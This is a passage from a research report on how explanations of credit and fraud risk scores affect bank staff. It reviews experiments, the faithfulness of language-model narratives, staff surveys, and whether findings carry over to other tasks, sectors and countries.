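People who saw all the data don't seem to have challenged decisions indiscriminately, since 94% of them accepted the correct refusal. But that applicant was an easy case, with four debt collection accounts and 96% of the credit limit in use. A borderline applicant would have been a better test of whether the format encourages unnecessary challenges.

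The overall scores also depend on the algorithm's unusually high error rate of three decisions in five. If it had been wrong in only 15% of cases, with the three kinds of error equally common, people would have judged about 92% of decisions correctly with all the data and 90% with the rule. The gap would have shrunk from 7 points to 2, although people with the rule would still have missed more of the algorithm's errors.

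Participants who saw all the available data were better at noticing when the algorithm was wrong, but fewer of them thought they had enough information (62%, compared with 74% to 78% for the other formats) or felt confident that they could challenge a wrong decision (72%, compared with 76% to 78%). They were also much worse at naming the feature that mattered most to the algorithm.

A loan officer has more experience than a consumer and is not judging his own application, so these percentages don't apply directly to officers. But officers face similar errors. In the German severance case, a screen showing "no current income" might help the adviser spot the problem, but the FCA results suggest that she could also just confirm that the man had no current income and check nothing else.

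The experiment shows that the content of an explanation matters, and that the best content depends on the kind of error. All four explanations were tables, so it can't show whether a chart or a paragraph would have worked better.

### How a language model turns numbers into prose

To produce a narrative, software first calculates an attribution, usually with SHAP. It then gives a language model the most important features, their values and contributions, a description of the task, and writing instructions. The language model doesn't need access to the credit model.

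Cedro and Martens (2026), in *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations*, distinguish between two kinds of text explanation. A description puts the list of features into sentences, one feature after another. A narrative has a beginning, a middle and an end, and connects the features with words that express cause and effect. Cedro and Martens argue that people understand narratives better and propose rules for generating them.

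Connected prose makes patterns sound like causes, and it may also make a questionable reason less noticeable. In Cedro and Martens's credit example, the applicant's sex slightly improved the score. This appears on its own line in the SHAP list, but in the narrative it shares a sentence with the purpose of the loan, as one of two smaller favourable effects. A reviewer skimming the file would probably be more likely to notice it in the list.

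Cedro and Martens found that empty, repetitive text can match or beat real explanations on standard automatic measures of language quality. Banks therefore need to check faithfulness separately, meaning whether the text agrees with the attribution behind it.

*An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) describes such a check. A language model reads the finished text and extracts each feature's rank (its place in the order of mention), sign (whether it raised or lowered the prediction) and value. The system compares these with the SHAP table and lists any mismatches. Another step turns the list into feedback so that the model that wrote the text can revise it.

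Marta's narrative would fail this check, even though it looked fine:

| Feature | In the attribution | In the narrative | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt payments, 42% of income | 1st, raises risk | 1st, raises risk | Correct |
| Nine years with one employer | 2nd, lowers risk | 3rd, lowers risk | Wrong rank |
| Missed payment eight months ago | 3rd, raises risk | 2nd, raises risk | Wrong rank |

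Her job moved the estimate by 5 points and the missed payment moved it by 4, but the narrative mentions the missed payment first. This small mistake makes her sound slightly worse. A text could also pass all three parts of the check and still mislead, because the check doesn't cover phrases like "mainly because". Even a text that matches the attribution exactly will be inaccurate if the attribution is wrong.

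### Errors that sound right

Language models are very good at copying an attribution, which ranks the features behind a prediction. In *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk*, Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave three language models the attributions for 500 loan predictions from each of two credit models and asked them to repeat the rankings. The 3,000 answers contained one error, in which a language model changed a feature's time span from two years to two months.

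The language models did much worse when they had to work out the ranking themselves from the application and the predicted risk. When asked to name the four most important of 24 features, they got 6% to 23% right, depending on the language model and the credit model. Random guessing would get about 17%. Giving them two worked examples raised the best result to 52%. A bank that doesn't give a chatbot the attribution will mostly get a plausible guess when it asks why its credit model refused somebody.

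The same caution applies when a language model does the scoring. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) checks the model's stated reasons against SHAP values, because those reasons may not reflect how the model reached its prediction.

Geng and colleagues asked only for ranked lists, which have no connecting words and don't show whether a factor raised or lowered the risk. Prose leaves more room for mistakes. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) includes a credit narrative that gives age, income, home ownership and the plan to use the loan for a business venture as reasons for a borrower's high risk. According to the feature attribution, age, income and the venture had all lowered the risk. The largest factor, the size of the loan, isn't among the reasons. Age comes first in the text, although it had less than a tenth of the loan size's influence and was not among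 the main factors supplied to the language model. The paper notes that this narrative would pass a casual review.

*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) helps explain why errors like these are hard to notice. It tested several language models on four data sets, including one of German credit applications. The two small models got the sign of a feature's effect right only 71% to 76% of the time. The models had the most difficulty with the German data, mainly because having no checking account, no known savings, or a credit history labelled "critical" had improved applicants' scores, although all three sound bad. The models tended to write the effect one would expect instead of the one the attribution showed.

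An officer has the same expectations, so if he reads that a critical credit history counted against an applicant, he has no reason to doubt it. The correct text, which says that the history counted in the applicant's favor, would look like a mistake to him. It would also be more useful, because a credit model that rewards a critical credit history may be using a strange pattern and deserves a closer look. When the language model writes the expected reason instead, the officer doesn't see that sign.

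The paper also reports that some language models invented a reason for an unfavourable decision when nothing in the data seemed to support it. A bare attribution would show a few small contributions, and an officer might conclude that the grounds for refusal were weak. A fluent paragraph with an invented reason would remove that warning.

Larger models did much better, and the paper links faithfulness to a model's price. It also found that narratives were more faithful for some social groups than for others, but not with Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-4.1, neither of which is among the strongest models now. The problem may fade, but a bank that needs thousands of explanations a day has a reason to choose a cheap model. The bank should at least run the automatic check on every text and show the numbers beside it.

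### Matching the format to the task

No format did best at everything, and much of the evidence isn't about decisions. The following matches seem reasonable for a bank choosing what to show its staff.

| Task | Format | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a wrong entry in the data | Short list of the features the model used, with their values | Decisions by consumers in Belton and colleagues; a small advantage |
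| Noticing that the model ignored something important | All the available data, with typical values for comparison | Decisions by consumers in the same experiment; a large advantage |
| Seeing whether a correction would change the result | What-if tool or counterfactual | Mostly reasoning; similar tools increased over-reliance among the public |
| Deciding quickly whether an alert needs attention | Short text in plain language | Analysts' opinions |
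| Testing a model's behaviour | Attribution with exact numbers | Reported use by developers, not a comparison |
| Telling customers why a change would not have helped | Semi-factual with the hidden reason | Preference only |

Marta's case shows why an officer might need a what-if tool. After the phone call, her officer wants to know what the model would have estimated without the missed payment. If he subtracts the 4 points that the attribution assigns to it, he gets 16%, and the recommendation is still to decline. But the missed payment adds 5 points when the estimate already includes her debts. A what-if tool would rerun the model without the missed payment and give him the correct answer of 15%, which changes the recommendation to approve.

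The same tool could do harm if he explored the model with it at length and became overconfident, as participants in an experiment by He and colleagues seem to have done. Letting him test a specific correction after he has recorded his own opinion is probably safer, but no study has tried this with loan officers.

A bank could test formats on its own staff with old applications, planting both wrong data and faulty logic as the FCA did. Showing features and a rule made an 18-point difference (77% versus 59%) in judgements of the over-weighted feature. About 100 judgements per format, each from a different officer, would usually be enough to detect an effect that large. Detecting the 2-point advantage in finding wrong data would take about 2,500 per format, and few banks have that many loan officers.

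## Does what staff say about trust match what they do?

Questionnaires usually record what staff say about a system in general, but a bank needs to know what they do when the system is wrong about a particular borrower or payment. Surveys are much easier to run than tests that plant errors in old applications, and they can reach hundreds of employees, while the experiments with fraud analysts had only three participants.

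### Surveys of finance employees

Among four recent surveys, only one clearly measured explainability. Yaseen and Al-Amarneh (2025), in *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence-Driven Fraud Detection in Banking*, surveyed 409 auditors, compliance officers, risk managers and AI specialists in the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. Respondents used a five-point scale to rate the system's transparency, defined as how well people could interpret and audit its decisions. They also rated its fairness, their trust in it, and their bank's readiness to adopt such systems. People who considered the systems more transparent reported more trust, and trust was the strongest predictor of adoption. However, the transparency scale measures only respondents' impressions, so it doesn't show whether they saw a chart, a list of reasons or a bare score.

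Yuniawan, Hersugondo and colleagues, in *Determinants of artificial intelligence adoption in the financial services industry*, surveyed 489 lower-level employees in Indonesia who were working on AI pilot projects. The survey had no scale for trust or explainability. Its closest item was a statement about feeling confident with AI products because they are clear and easy to understand. Employees who rated themselves as knowledgeable and confident were more likely to say they intended to use AI, and those who saw more drawbacks were less likely to.

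The paper concludes that perceived risks influenced employees more than perceived benefits, but its questions can't show this because all five statements in the "risks and benefits" scale describe drawbacks, for example that AI should not make critical decisions. On average, respondents leaned towards agreeing with these statements (3.63 out of 5) and towards intending to use AI (3.78).

*AI and FinTech adoption in Jordanian banking* (Othman, 2025) surveyed 460 people, 280 of whom worked for banks. The rest were regulators, policymakers and users of financial technology. Average agreement with positive statements about AI was high (4.3 out of 5), but the questionnaire had no scale for explainability or for trust in a risk score. The study's main results are also hard to interpret. The strongest reported link is from API integration (connections between software systems) to AI adoption, but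 the printed questionnaire has no questions about API integration.

In *Adoption of artificial intelligence-based credit risk assessment and fraud detection*, Goyal, Garg and Malik (2025) surveyed bank professionals who routinely use AI to assess risk and fraud, the group closest to the staff in this report. Those who found the technology easy to use had a better attitude towards it, but ease of use had no significant direct link to their intention to keep using it. The abstract gives no country or sample size and doesn't mention explainability.

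### How answers become paths

One question is an unreliable measure of something like trust, so researchers ask several and combine the answers into a scale. They check that the questions within a scale go together and that different scales measure different things. Then they estimate a structural equation model, a set of linked regressions between the scales. A simple version might be

trust = a × transparency + other influences

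intention = b × trust + other influences

where a and b are called path coefficients. Researchers usually express each scale in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. In the Indonesian survey, the path from knowledge to intention was 0.448. Among employees with similar answers on the other scales, those who rated their knowledge one standard deviation higher reported an intention 0.448 standard deviations higher.

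Multiplying the two coefficients gives the indirect path from transparency to intention. If a is 0.5 and b is 0.6, it is 0.30.

The researchers choose the direction of the arrows based on their theory, and often can't confirm it from the answers. Perhaps people who already intend to use a system come to trust it, and therefore describe it as transparent. This reversed model, with the same two coefficients, also predicts a correlation of 0.30 between transparency and intention, so it fits the answers equally well.

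### A strong path when everyone sees the same screen

A strong path can appear even when explanations have no effect. In an invented example, a hundred fraud analysts use the same model and see the same kind of explanation, but half are enthusiastic about AI in general and half are sceptical.

| Group | Transparency ratings | Trust ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 50 enthusiasts | Half give 4, half give 5 | Half give 4, half give 5 |
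| 50 sceptics | Half give 2, half give 3 | Half give 2, half give 3 |

Suppose the two ratings are unrelated within each group, so an enthusiast who gives transparency a 5 is no more likely to give trust a 5 than one who gives transparency a 4. Across all 100 analysts, the path from transparency to trust is still 0.80. (The variance of each rating is 1.25, of which 1 comes from the difference between the groups, and 1 / 1.25 = 0.80.) Everyone saw the same kind of explanation, so it can't be the reason some analysts trust the model more than others, and the 0.80 isn't evidence that better explanations would greatly increase trust.

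The path also can't show whether the trust is deserved, because its calculation doesn't include the model's accuracy. If the analysts gave the same answers about a model that was right 85% of the time and one that was right 55% of the time, the path would be 0.80 for both.

### Shared method, timing and volunteers

General enthusiasm is one example of a wider problem called common method bias. When the same person answers every question in one sitting, a good mood or a habit of agreeing can affect all the answers and make unrelated scales appear connected.

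Yaseen and Al-Amarneh used a common test for this and found that a single factor accounted for 32.4% of the variation in answers, below the usual warning level of 50%. That is not very reassuring, because if one general attitude explained 32.4% of the variation in every answer, any two questions would correlate at about 0.32 even if nothing else connected them. Scales that average several questions would correlate more strongly.

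Yuniawan and colleagues used a stricter check. They added a measure unrelated to the topic and found that it barely correlated with the other scales. This makes it less likely that respondents had a general habit of agreeing, but such a measure would probably not detect enthusiasm for AI.

Yaseen and Al-Amarneh also tried to show that trust leads to adoption and not the reverse. They used respondents' earlier experience with AI outside banking as an instrument, a variable that should affect adoption only by changing trust. But their main model includes a direct path from AI experience to adoption, and people who have used AI elsewhere may be more willing to adopt it simply because they know how to use it. In another analysis, trust predicted adoption six months later. They describe only one period of data collection, from July to December 2024, and don't explain how they obtained the later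 measurement. Both analyses test whether trust leads to adoption, so even if they were sound, they couldn't show that explanations cause trust.

One of Yaseen and Al-Amarneh's group comparisons is partly circular. People with high exposure to AI scored higher on adoption than those with low exposure (4.42 against 4.08), but the high-exposure group included only people who also considered AI fair and had more than 11 years' experience. The low-exposure group had less experience and considered AI biased. The difference in adoption could come from any of these characteristics.

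People who choose to answer may also differ from those who don't. In Indonesia, the researchers invited 1,405 employees and used 489 responses, about 35%. If the employees who didn't take part had an average intention of 3.0, the average for everyone invited would be about 3.3, not 3.78. Yuniawan and colleagues found no significant differences between early and late respondents, but that comparison leaves out employees who never responded. All the invited employees were already working on AI pilots.

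### From intention to reliance

Yuniawan and colleagues acknowledge that intentions don't always lead to action. In lending, there is also a gap between using a system and relying on it. The bank puts the score in the file, so Marta's officer has no real choice about using it and can only decide whether to follow it. Ruiz and Becker could both say they intend to keep using the model, even though Ruiz's overrides mostly correct errors while Becker's mostly introduce new ones.

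Researchers can measure reliance more directly if they record a person's opinion before and after the advice. Scharowski and colleagues describe a measure called weight of advice, which is the share of the distance to the advice that a person moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose Marta's officer first puts her risk at 10%, sees the model's estimate of 20%, and settles on 14%. He moved 4 of the 10 percentage points between his first estimate and the model's, so his weight of advice is 0.4. This measures how much the score influenced him, but not whether it should have.

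Experiments on trust can seem to contradict each other when some use the word for an attitude and others for behaviour. Scharowski and colleagues compare two examples. One, in which people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, measured trust as the share of the machine's predictions that people followed, and found that explanations increased it. The other, about university admissions, measured trust with a questionnaire. Seeing how the algorithm worked improved people's understanding but didn't change their trust. The same explanation could therefore lead people to follow more of a system's predictions without changing how much they say they trust it.

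### When attitude and behaviour diverge

The experiments in earlier sections recorded what people said as well as how they decided, and the two often differed.

| Participants | What they said | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud analysts | They were sure of 36% of decisions with LIME explanations and 24% with the score alone | They escalated about as many payments, with no significant gain in accuracy |
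| Investors in the online lending game | They thought the AI was about equally accurate with and without explanations | They gave its predictions about 27% less weight when they saw explanations |
| Loan specialists | More of them chose the exact probability than a band | They decided more accurately with the 50% band |
| UK consumers judging credit decisions | They felt less able to challenge a wrong decision when they saw all the data | They noticed faulty logic more often |

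The first two rows especially show the limits of surveys. A bank that used only a questionnaire would have overestimated the effect of explanations on the analysts and missed their effect on the investors.

The gap between what staff say and what they do is probably widest where they have little freedom, like the German advisers who can't overturn a red light. Attitudes should predict behaviour better when staff can choose freely and are asked about the case in front of them. For a sample of files, a bank could ask its officers how likely the score is to be right about this applicant, then compare their answers with their decisions and the eventual repayments. A single question about trust in the system might get a 4 out of 5 from both Ruiz and Becker, even though Ruiz's ratings would probably drop on many of the files where the model was wrong and Becker's would not. A higher rating would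 not always be good, because the explanations that raised trust in the small loan simulation also made people more willing to accept the less accurate system.

### What executives say about opaque models

Surveys of executives are even less direct evidence of how loan officers and fraud analysts make decisions. According to EconoTimes' *63% of Bank Executives Would Trade AI Transparency for Performance* (2026), FT Longitude, the Financial Times' research arm, surveyed 300 bank executives in 31 countries in June and July 2026. Of these, 63% would consider less transparent AI in return for better performance, and only 18% said their banks had fully operational, embedded governance processes for AI models.

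SAS and Microsoft sponsored the research, and both have a commercial interest in the subject. SAS sells data and AI software, and its October announcements included an AI governance product on Microsoft's marketplace (SAS, 2026). A survey that finds a lack of governance is useful advertising for such a product, though this doesn't make the figures wrong.

The 63% figure comes from a hypothetical question, and press reports differ in how definite they make the answer sound. EconoTimes writes that executives would "consider" an opaque model. *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (Gibson, 2026) describes them as willing to use one if it offered better performance, returns or liquidity than an explainable alternative. *Banks Embrace AI but Lag on Governance* (Noto, 2026) says they would "choose" one. The wording matters because an executive might consider an opaque model and then reject it after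 talking to the bank's lawyers.

Another survey seems to point the other way. *As AI expands, finance leaders demand transparency* (Davison, 2026) reports that 71% of more than 2,000 senior finance decision-makers would reject a tool that was 99% accurate if it could not explain its answers. The two results need not conflict, because the surveys asked different people and the second was not limited to banks. If the same people had answered both, at least 34% (63 + 71 − 100) would have said both that they might accept an opaque model and that they would reject one. The wording probably matters too, since the first survey's question mentioned a benefit of giving up transparency and the second's drew attention to the missing explanation. The second survey also came from a software company, Sage, whose technology chief used the results to argue for more transparent AI products.

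Executives' answers about current practice are more informative than their hypothetical choices, though still self-reported. All but one of the 300 banks used AI in credit or risk decisions, but SAS reports that only 59% had at least partly integrated it into their decision processes, and that it influenced business departments' decisions at least once a month at just over half. Ten percent of executives said AI already made autonomous credit or risk decisions at scale, while 76% expected this within five years.

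SAS's *Study*, a press release about a separate survey by the research firm IDC, reports that 47% of banks face a "trust dilemma", meaning they either underuse reliable AI or rely too heavily on AI they have not properly validated. These two problems need opposite remedies, so a bank can't use the combined figure to decide whether its staff should follow their scores more or less often.

Executives influence staff mainly by choosing the models, setting the rules for overrides and deciding what appears on the screen. A bank that buys an opaque model can still show its officers reasons for a score, since SHAP, LIME and counterfactual tools can all generate them. An executive who accepts an opaque model may therefore give staff more explanation than one who insists on a simple model but displays only its score.

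## Do findings carry over to other tasks, sectors and countries?

Marta's bank will probably never run a large experiment on its own officers, so it has to decide how much it can learn from experiments done elsewhere. Suppose its managers read that explanations helped an Asian microlender reduce defaults. The bank's officers, model, files and loans all differ from the microlender's, and any of these differences could make explanations useless or even harmful at the bank.

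### What has to match

A more accurate model doesn't always lead to better joint decisions. Dell'Acqua argues in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* that people have less reason to stay attentive as an AI system improves, so a very good system can produce worse results than a mediocre one. Dell'Acqua tested this in an experiment in which 181 professional recruiters reviewed 44 résumés. According to Yang and colleagues, the recruiters screened less well when they trusted a high-performing system too much. Agarwal and colleagues found that fact-checkers also put in less effort when the AI was confident. A bank's own findings may therefore stop applying when it upgrades its model, even if the staff and the screen stay the same.

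How often staff see the model fail also matters. Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, had 1,511 online volunteers guess whether couples who had met at speed-dating events wanted a second date. Participants guessed alone, then revised their guesses after seeing an AI's prediction. Some also saw an explanation, and some learned the true outcome after each couple. Explanations did not reliably change how far people moved towards the AI's prediction, while learning the outcomes made them move further. But participants who followed the AI and then found that their first guess had been better trusted it much less afterwards, and often moved away from its advice. Neither explanations nor feedback improved accuracy much. Fraud analysts get feedback much sooner than loan officers, so the two groups could come to treat equally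 accurate models very differently.

Staff may also have information that the model doesn't. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, but patient information that the AI lacked did.

The same change in behaviour can be a gain or a loss, depending on what each kind of error costs. In the second fraud experiment, participants using LIME declined fewer customers but missed more frauds. That pattern would lose the retailer money, but it would look like an improvement in an experiment that paid the same for every correct decision.

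Incentives affect how staff judge risk as well as what they decide. *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking* (Cole, Kanz and Klapper, 2012) reports experiments with commercial bank loan officers, many of them very experienced. Strong performance pay led to more careful screening and more profitable lending, but these effects were weaker when the bank paid the bonus later. Officers on more permissive pay schemes also rated loans as less risky. An explanation of a risk score could easily look ineffective at a bank whose bonuses give officers a reason to see every applicant as safe.

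The main finance studies differ on most of these points.

| Who decided | The system alone | What could reveal its errors | Costlier mistake | Incentives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators at an Asian microlender, in *1 + 1 > 2?* | About half the evaluators' default rate | Conflicting reasons and a file of up to about 70 items | Lending to a defaulter | Unclear |
| Three fraud analysts, in Amarasinghe and colleagues | Lost about as much money as the analysts, or more | Over 100 fields, but no feedback | Approving a fraud | Unclear; lighter workload than usual |
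| 149 US loan specialists who saw bands | Right 82% of the time | Nothing in the file | Neither | Ten cents per correct decision |
| 27 German bankers, in Yang and colleagues | Slightly more accurate than the bankers | Very little, since both had the same seven facts | Neither | €10 for correct advice, on two of ten loans |
| 24 Chinese loan officers, in Chen and colleagues | Estimated profit 8% below the officers' | A half-hour meeting with the borrower | Often lending too little | Approval targets; loan quality counted equally from July 2024 |
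| Suppliers giving trade credit, in Costello and colleagues | As good as staff for well-documented customers | Their own dealings with the customer | Late payment, set against lost sales | Partly to win orders |

From December 2027, a European lender that copied the microlender would also have duties under the EU's AI Act that a payment firm copying the fraud experiment would not.

### Why the microlender and fraud results can both be right

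Explanations helped the microlender's evaluators when they had a long file, but brought the fraud analysts no measurable gain. Chance in a small sample probably doesn't fully explain this difference. Evaluators with explanations and a long file removed about 40% of the defaults that remained under the AI. A 40% cut in the fraud analysts' losses would have lowered regret by 3.6 points, from 8.9% to 5.3%, but their results with TreeSHAP were consistent with a reduction of at most about 2.4 points. The comparison is rough because default rates and regret measure different things.

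One likely reason is that the microlender had a stronger model relative to its staff. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment by Bansal and colleagues (2021) in which explanations helped only when the AI did better than people working alone. The microlender's AI easily met that condition, but the fraud model didn't, since on two batches of payments it alone would have lost at least as much money as the analysts did. A better model isn't enough, though, because explanations made participants' decisions worse in the online lending game even though the AI was more accurate than they were.

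The findings may also depend on which cases staff review. The microlender's evaluators did best when they treated conflict among the model's reasons as a warning sign. Suppose that the reasons conflict in 10 of every 100 loan files, and that the model is wrong about 4 of those 10 and 6 of the other 90. The model is then wrong about 40% of the files with conflicting reasons, compared with 10% of all files. The fraud analysts saw only payments with middling scores, which often result from some factors raising the score and others lowering it. Suppose that the reasons conflict for 80 of every 100 such payments, and that the model is wrong about 17 of those 80 and 3 of the other 20. The model is then wrong about 21% of the payments with conflicting reasons, compared with 20% of all the payments the analysts saw, so a conflict is little use as a warning. These numbers are invented, but the fraud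 team could check the idea with its own data.

The evaluators also recorded a decision before they saw the recommendation, but copying that step may do little for people who have nothing to check an explanation against. The loan-approval participants in He and colleagues' study decided first too, and explanations still made them more likely to abandon correct answers. They saw only eleven facts about each applicant, about as many as in the microlender's short file, and explanations didn't help the evaluators with that file either. He and colleagues' participants were members of the public, though, so inexperience could also account for the result.

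### Evidence from medicine

Kraft and colleagues tested explanations on eight professional sleep scorers, who mark arousals (brief disruptions of sleep) in overnight recordings. An AI system suggested where arousals began. In some sessions it also showed its confidence, its threshold for marking an arousal, and which signals had influenced its suggestion. Scorers used the system either from the start of scoring or to check work they had finished.

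On a scale from 1 to 10, the scorers' trust in the AI averaged 8.8 with explanations and 7.3 without. They rated their confidence in their own manual scoring at 8.4, slightly below their trust in the AI with explanations. When they used the AI from the start, explanations raised the median time they needed from 18 minutes to 36, partly because the researchers had told them to engage with the explanations. Explanations had also made fraud analysts slower and more confident.

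Whether the explanations improved the scoring is much less clear. Kraft and colleagues report that scorers performed about 30% better with explanations when they used the AI as a check. That figure is based on each scorer's F1, which penalises both missed arousals and false marks, divided by the AI's own F1 on the same recording. The scorers' F1 itself was 13% higher with explanations (0.59) than without (0.52). When scorers had the AI from the start, their F1 was lower with explanations (0.54) than without (0.58). Each of the four conditions used a different patient's recording, the same one for all eight scorers, so differences between patients could have produced any of these results.

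Whether the AI improved scoring depended on the standard used to judge it. Against the scorers' own consensus, their average F1 was 0.57 both before and after they checked their work with the AI. They found more of the arousals but also added more false ones. Against the clinical annotations used to train the AI, their F1 rose from 0.42 to 0.56. The scorers had moved towards the AI's standard, which is an improvement only if that standard is better than their own consensus.

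The researchers saw strong signs that one scorer, who said the AI had marked 95% of arousals correctly, trusted it too much. After checking with the AI, this scorer missed only 1 of the arousals in the consensus instead of 20, but made 236 false marks instead of 156. Judged against the clinical annotations instead of the consensus, however, the same scorer was more accurate with the AI's help. Lenders have a firmer standard for judging scores on the loans they make, because each borrower eventually repays or doesn't.

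The participants may also have been unusually favorable to AI. Many experts refused to take part, mainly because they feared losing their jobs to AI or giving away their expertise. A bank that asks for volunteers could have the same problem.

Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tested the effect of telling people about a model's limits before they use it. They had 418 British adults rate 15 AI predictions about whether a skin mark was melanoma. Each prediction came with a risk score, a reliability score and a map of the parts of the image that had influenced the AI. Beforehand, one group saw no example predictions, while others saw examples where the AI was confident, unconfident, or one of each. The last group saw one of each and also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photo could greatly change the prediction.

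Once the researchers accounted for differences between participants, the introduction made no significant difference to trust in the system as a whole. People who learned about the limits did rate individual predictions differently from those who saw no examples. But their ratings did not differ significantly from those of people who saw the same kind of examples without the warning, so the experiment doesn't show that the warning itself had an effect. The experiment also measured only ratings, so it can't show whether a warning would change anyone's decisions.

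The set of cases people saw seemed to matter more than the introduction. It accounted for about 31% of the variation in how well their trust matched the AI's performance, compared with about 3% for the introduction. Ventura and colleagues suggest that participants noticed differences in the AI's quality, but the set of cases accounted for only about 6% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves. Trust averaged about 70 out of 100, and someone who rates every prediction 70 will look perfectly calibrated if the AI is right 70% of the time and 20 points off if it is right half the time. Much of the 31% may therefore come from differences in the AI's accuracy between sets, rather than from changes in people's trust.

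Calibration did not improve over the 15 cases, which isn't surprising because participants never learned which predictions were correct. New loan officers also get little of this feedback in their first year or two. A bank could give them feedback sooner by having them practise on old applications whose outcomes it already knows.

### Professionals and lay people

In the lending game, members of the public judged borrowers, while property experts priced flats in another experiment by the same team. Both groups gave more weight to features that the explanations emphasised, which suggests that professional experience doesn't prevent the effect. Because the groups did different tasks, the results can't show whether experience weakens it. An ideal comparison would give staff and members of the public the same cases with the same explanations.

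Other studies give mixed evidence about expertise. Ahn and colleagues describe earlier experiments by Wang and Yin in which no explanation format improved people's calibration on a subject they knew little about, while two of the four formats helped modestly on a more familiar subject. Kraft and colleagues cite a study by Gaube and colleagues (2023) in which less experienced clinicians gained the most from explanations and experienced ones gained nothing significant. These results are compatible if people need some knowledge to check a reason, but experts would usually have thought of it already. If that holds in lending, explanations would help trainee officers more than customers or veteran officers. A bank could test this in a trial comparing officers with different lengths of service.

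Ahn and colleagues ran their experiment on two online platforms with different screen designs and found no significant difference in the results. This is useful evidence that findings about volunteers carry over to other volunteers, but it gives little reason to expect the same results from loan officers, who know the subject and answer to a manager.

### From one country to another

None of the experiments with finance staff described so far tested the same explanations in more than one country. The microlender and the German savings bank are in different countries, but their loans, models, files and staff also differ, so if explanations worked at one and failed at the other, we couldn't tell whether national culture played a part. The survey of bank employees in the United Arab Emirates and Qatar recorded only opinions.

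Some differences between countries are easier to identify than culture. The Chinese small-business lender operates without a personal bankruptcy law, so a generous officer there risks less than one in a country where borrowers can have their debts cancelled. Credit bureaus hold different data in different countries, which changes what an officer can add. Translation could matter for narrative explanations, since a phrase like "mainly because" may sound more or less certain in another language, while "+9 points" stays the same.

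Differences within a country can matter too. An officer who moves from a city branch to a rural one could wrongly assume that borrowers there default for the same reasons, much as the property experts applied a price pattern from western German cities to an eastern one.

A direct test would give officers in two countries the same applications and risk scores, with and without the same explanations. If 200 officers were enough to detect the effect of explanations in one country, detecting an equally large difference in that effect between the two countries would take about 800, and detecting a difference half as large would take about 3,200. Half the applications should come from each country, so that neither group of officers judges only unfamiliar borrowers.

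### A savings bank that wants to copy the microlender

A hypothetical German savings bank wants to copy the microlender's design, which includes a long file, reasons for the score, and a first decision that staff make before seeing the recommendation. The bank makes multi-year consumer loans, and its current system uses fixed rules and a traffic light, as is usual in Germany.

| Condition at the microlender | At the savings bank | Does it hold? |
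|---|---|---|
| Experienced staff | Risk analysts know lending well | Yes |
| Staff can overrule the system | Analysts can; front-desk advisers can't | Only for analysts |
| Staff decide before seeing the recommendation | The screen could hide the light until the analyst records an opinion | Yes, with a small change |
| The model is much better than staff alone | Nobody has compared the rules with the analysts | Unknown |
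| The model's reasons can conflict | A red light may come from a single rule | No |
| A long and varied file | Years of account history, but no data on hospital visits or gaming | Partly |
| Short loans at high interest | Long loans at lower interest | No |

The bank could get conflicting reasons by replacing its rules with a model that learns from data, but that model could bring duties under the AI Act that the rules avoid. Copying the file would also raise legal questions, because European data protection law tightly restricts the use of health information. The bank would find it very hard to justify including hospital visits. Account history could be a good substitute, but the bank would have to find out whether it helps analysts catch errors.

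The bankers in Yang and colleagues' study, who also worked at a large German savings bank, did not improve on the AI when both had the same few facts. Copying the explanations without also giving staff the long file may therefore not help them improve on the AI.

Default rates would make a poor main measure for a pilot. Suppose 2% of the bank's loans default and explanations would cut this to 1.2%, the same proportional gain as at the microlender. The bank would need about 3,900 loans with explanations and 3,900 without for a good chance of detecting the difference. One analyst making two decisions per working day would take about 18 years to get through them, and the bank would then have to wait to see which loans defaulted.

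A pilot using old applications with known outcomes would be much faster. Twenty analysts could each judge 60 files, half with reasons and half without, and record a decision before and after seeing the model's recommendation. If the model is wrong on about 15% of the files, the pilot would include 180 errors, 90 with reasons and 90 without. That is roughly enough to detect a rise from 30% to 50% in the share of errors that analysts correct, though the bank should add some files because decisions by the same analyst tend to be similar. At ten minutes per file, each analyst would spend ten hours on the pilot.

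The bank should count how many of the model's errors analysts correct and how many of its correct answers they change to wrong ones, separately for approvals and refusals. In the Arizona State University interview, Lu similarly advises banks to review how override rules affect both kinds of mistake. The pilot should also record the time per file and how likely analysts think each score is to be right. If the reasons raise those ratings equally for right and wrong scores, they reassure analysts without helping them find errors.

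Customers' reactions would not be a good substitute for these measures. Yang and colleagues found that customers followed joint advice from a banker and an AI about as closely whether the researchers labelled it as joint advice or as human advice. The banker's involvement seems to have worked mainly by making customers more comfortable, especially about riskier investments.

Analysts can't phone the applicants in old files, so the bank would still need a small live trial to find out what phone calls add. For each override, analysts could note whether they relied on something from the call or only on the file. The bank could then compare how the two kinds of override turned out, at least for the loans it granted.
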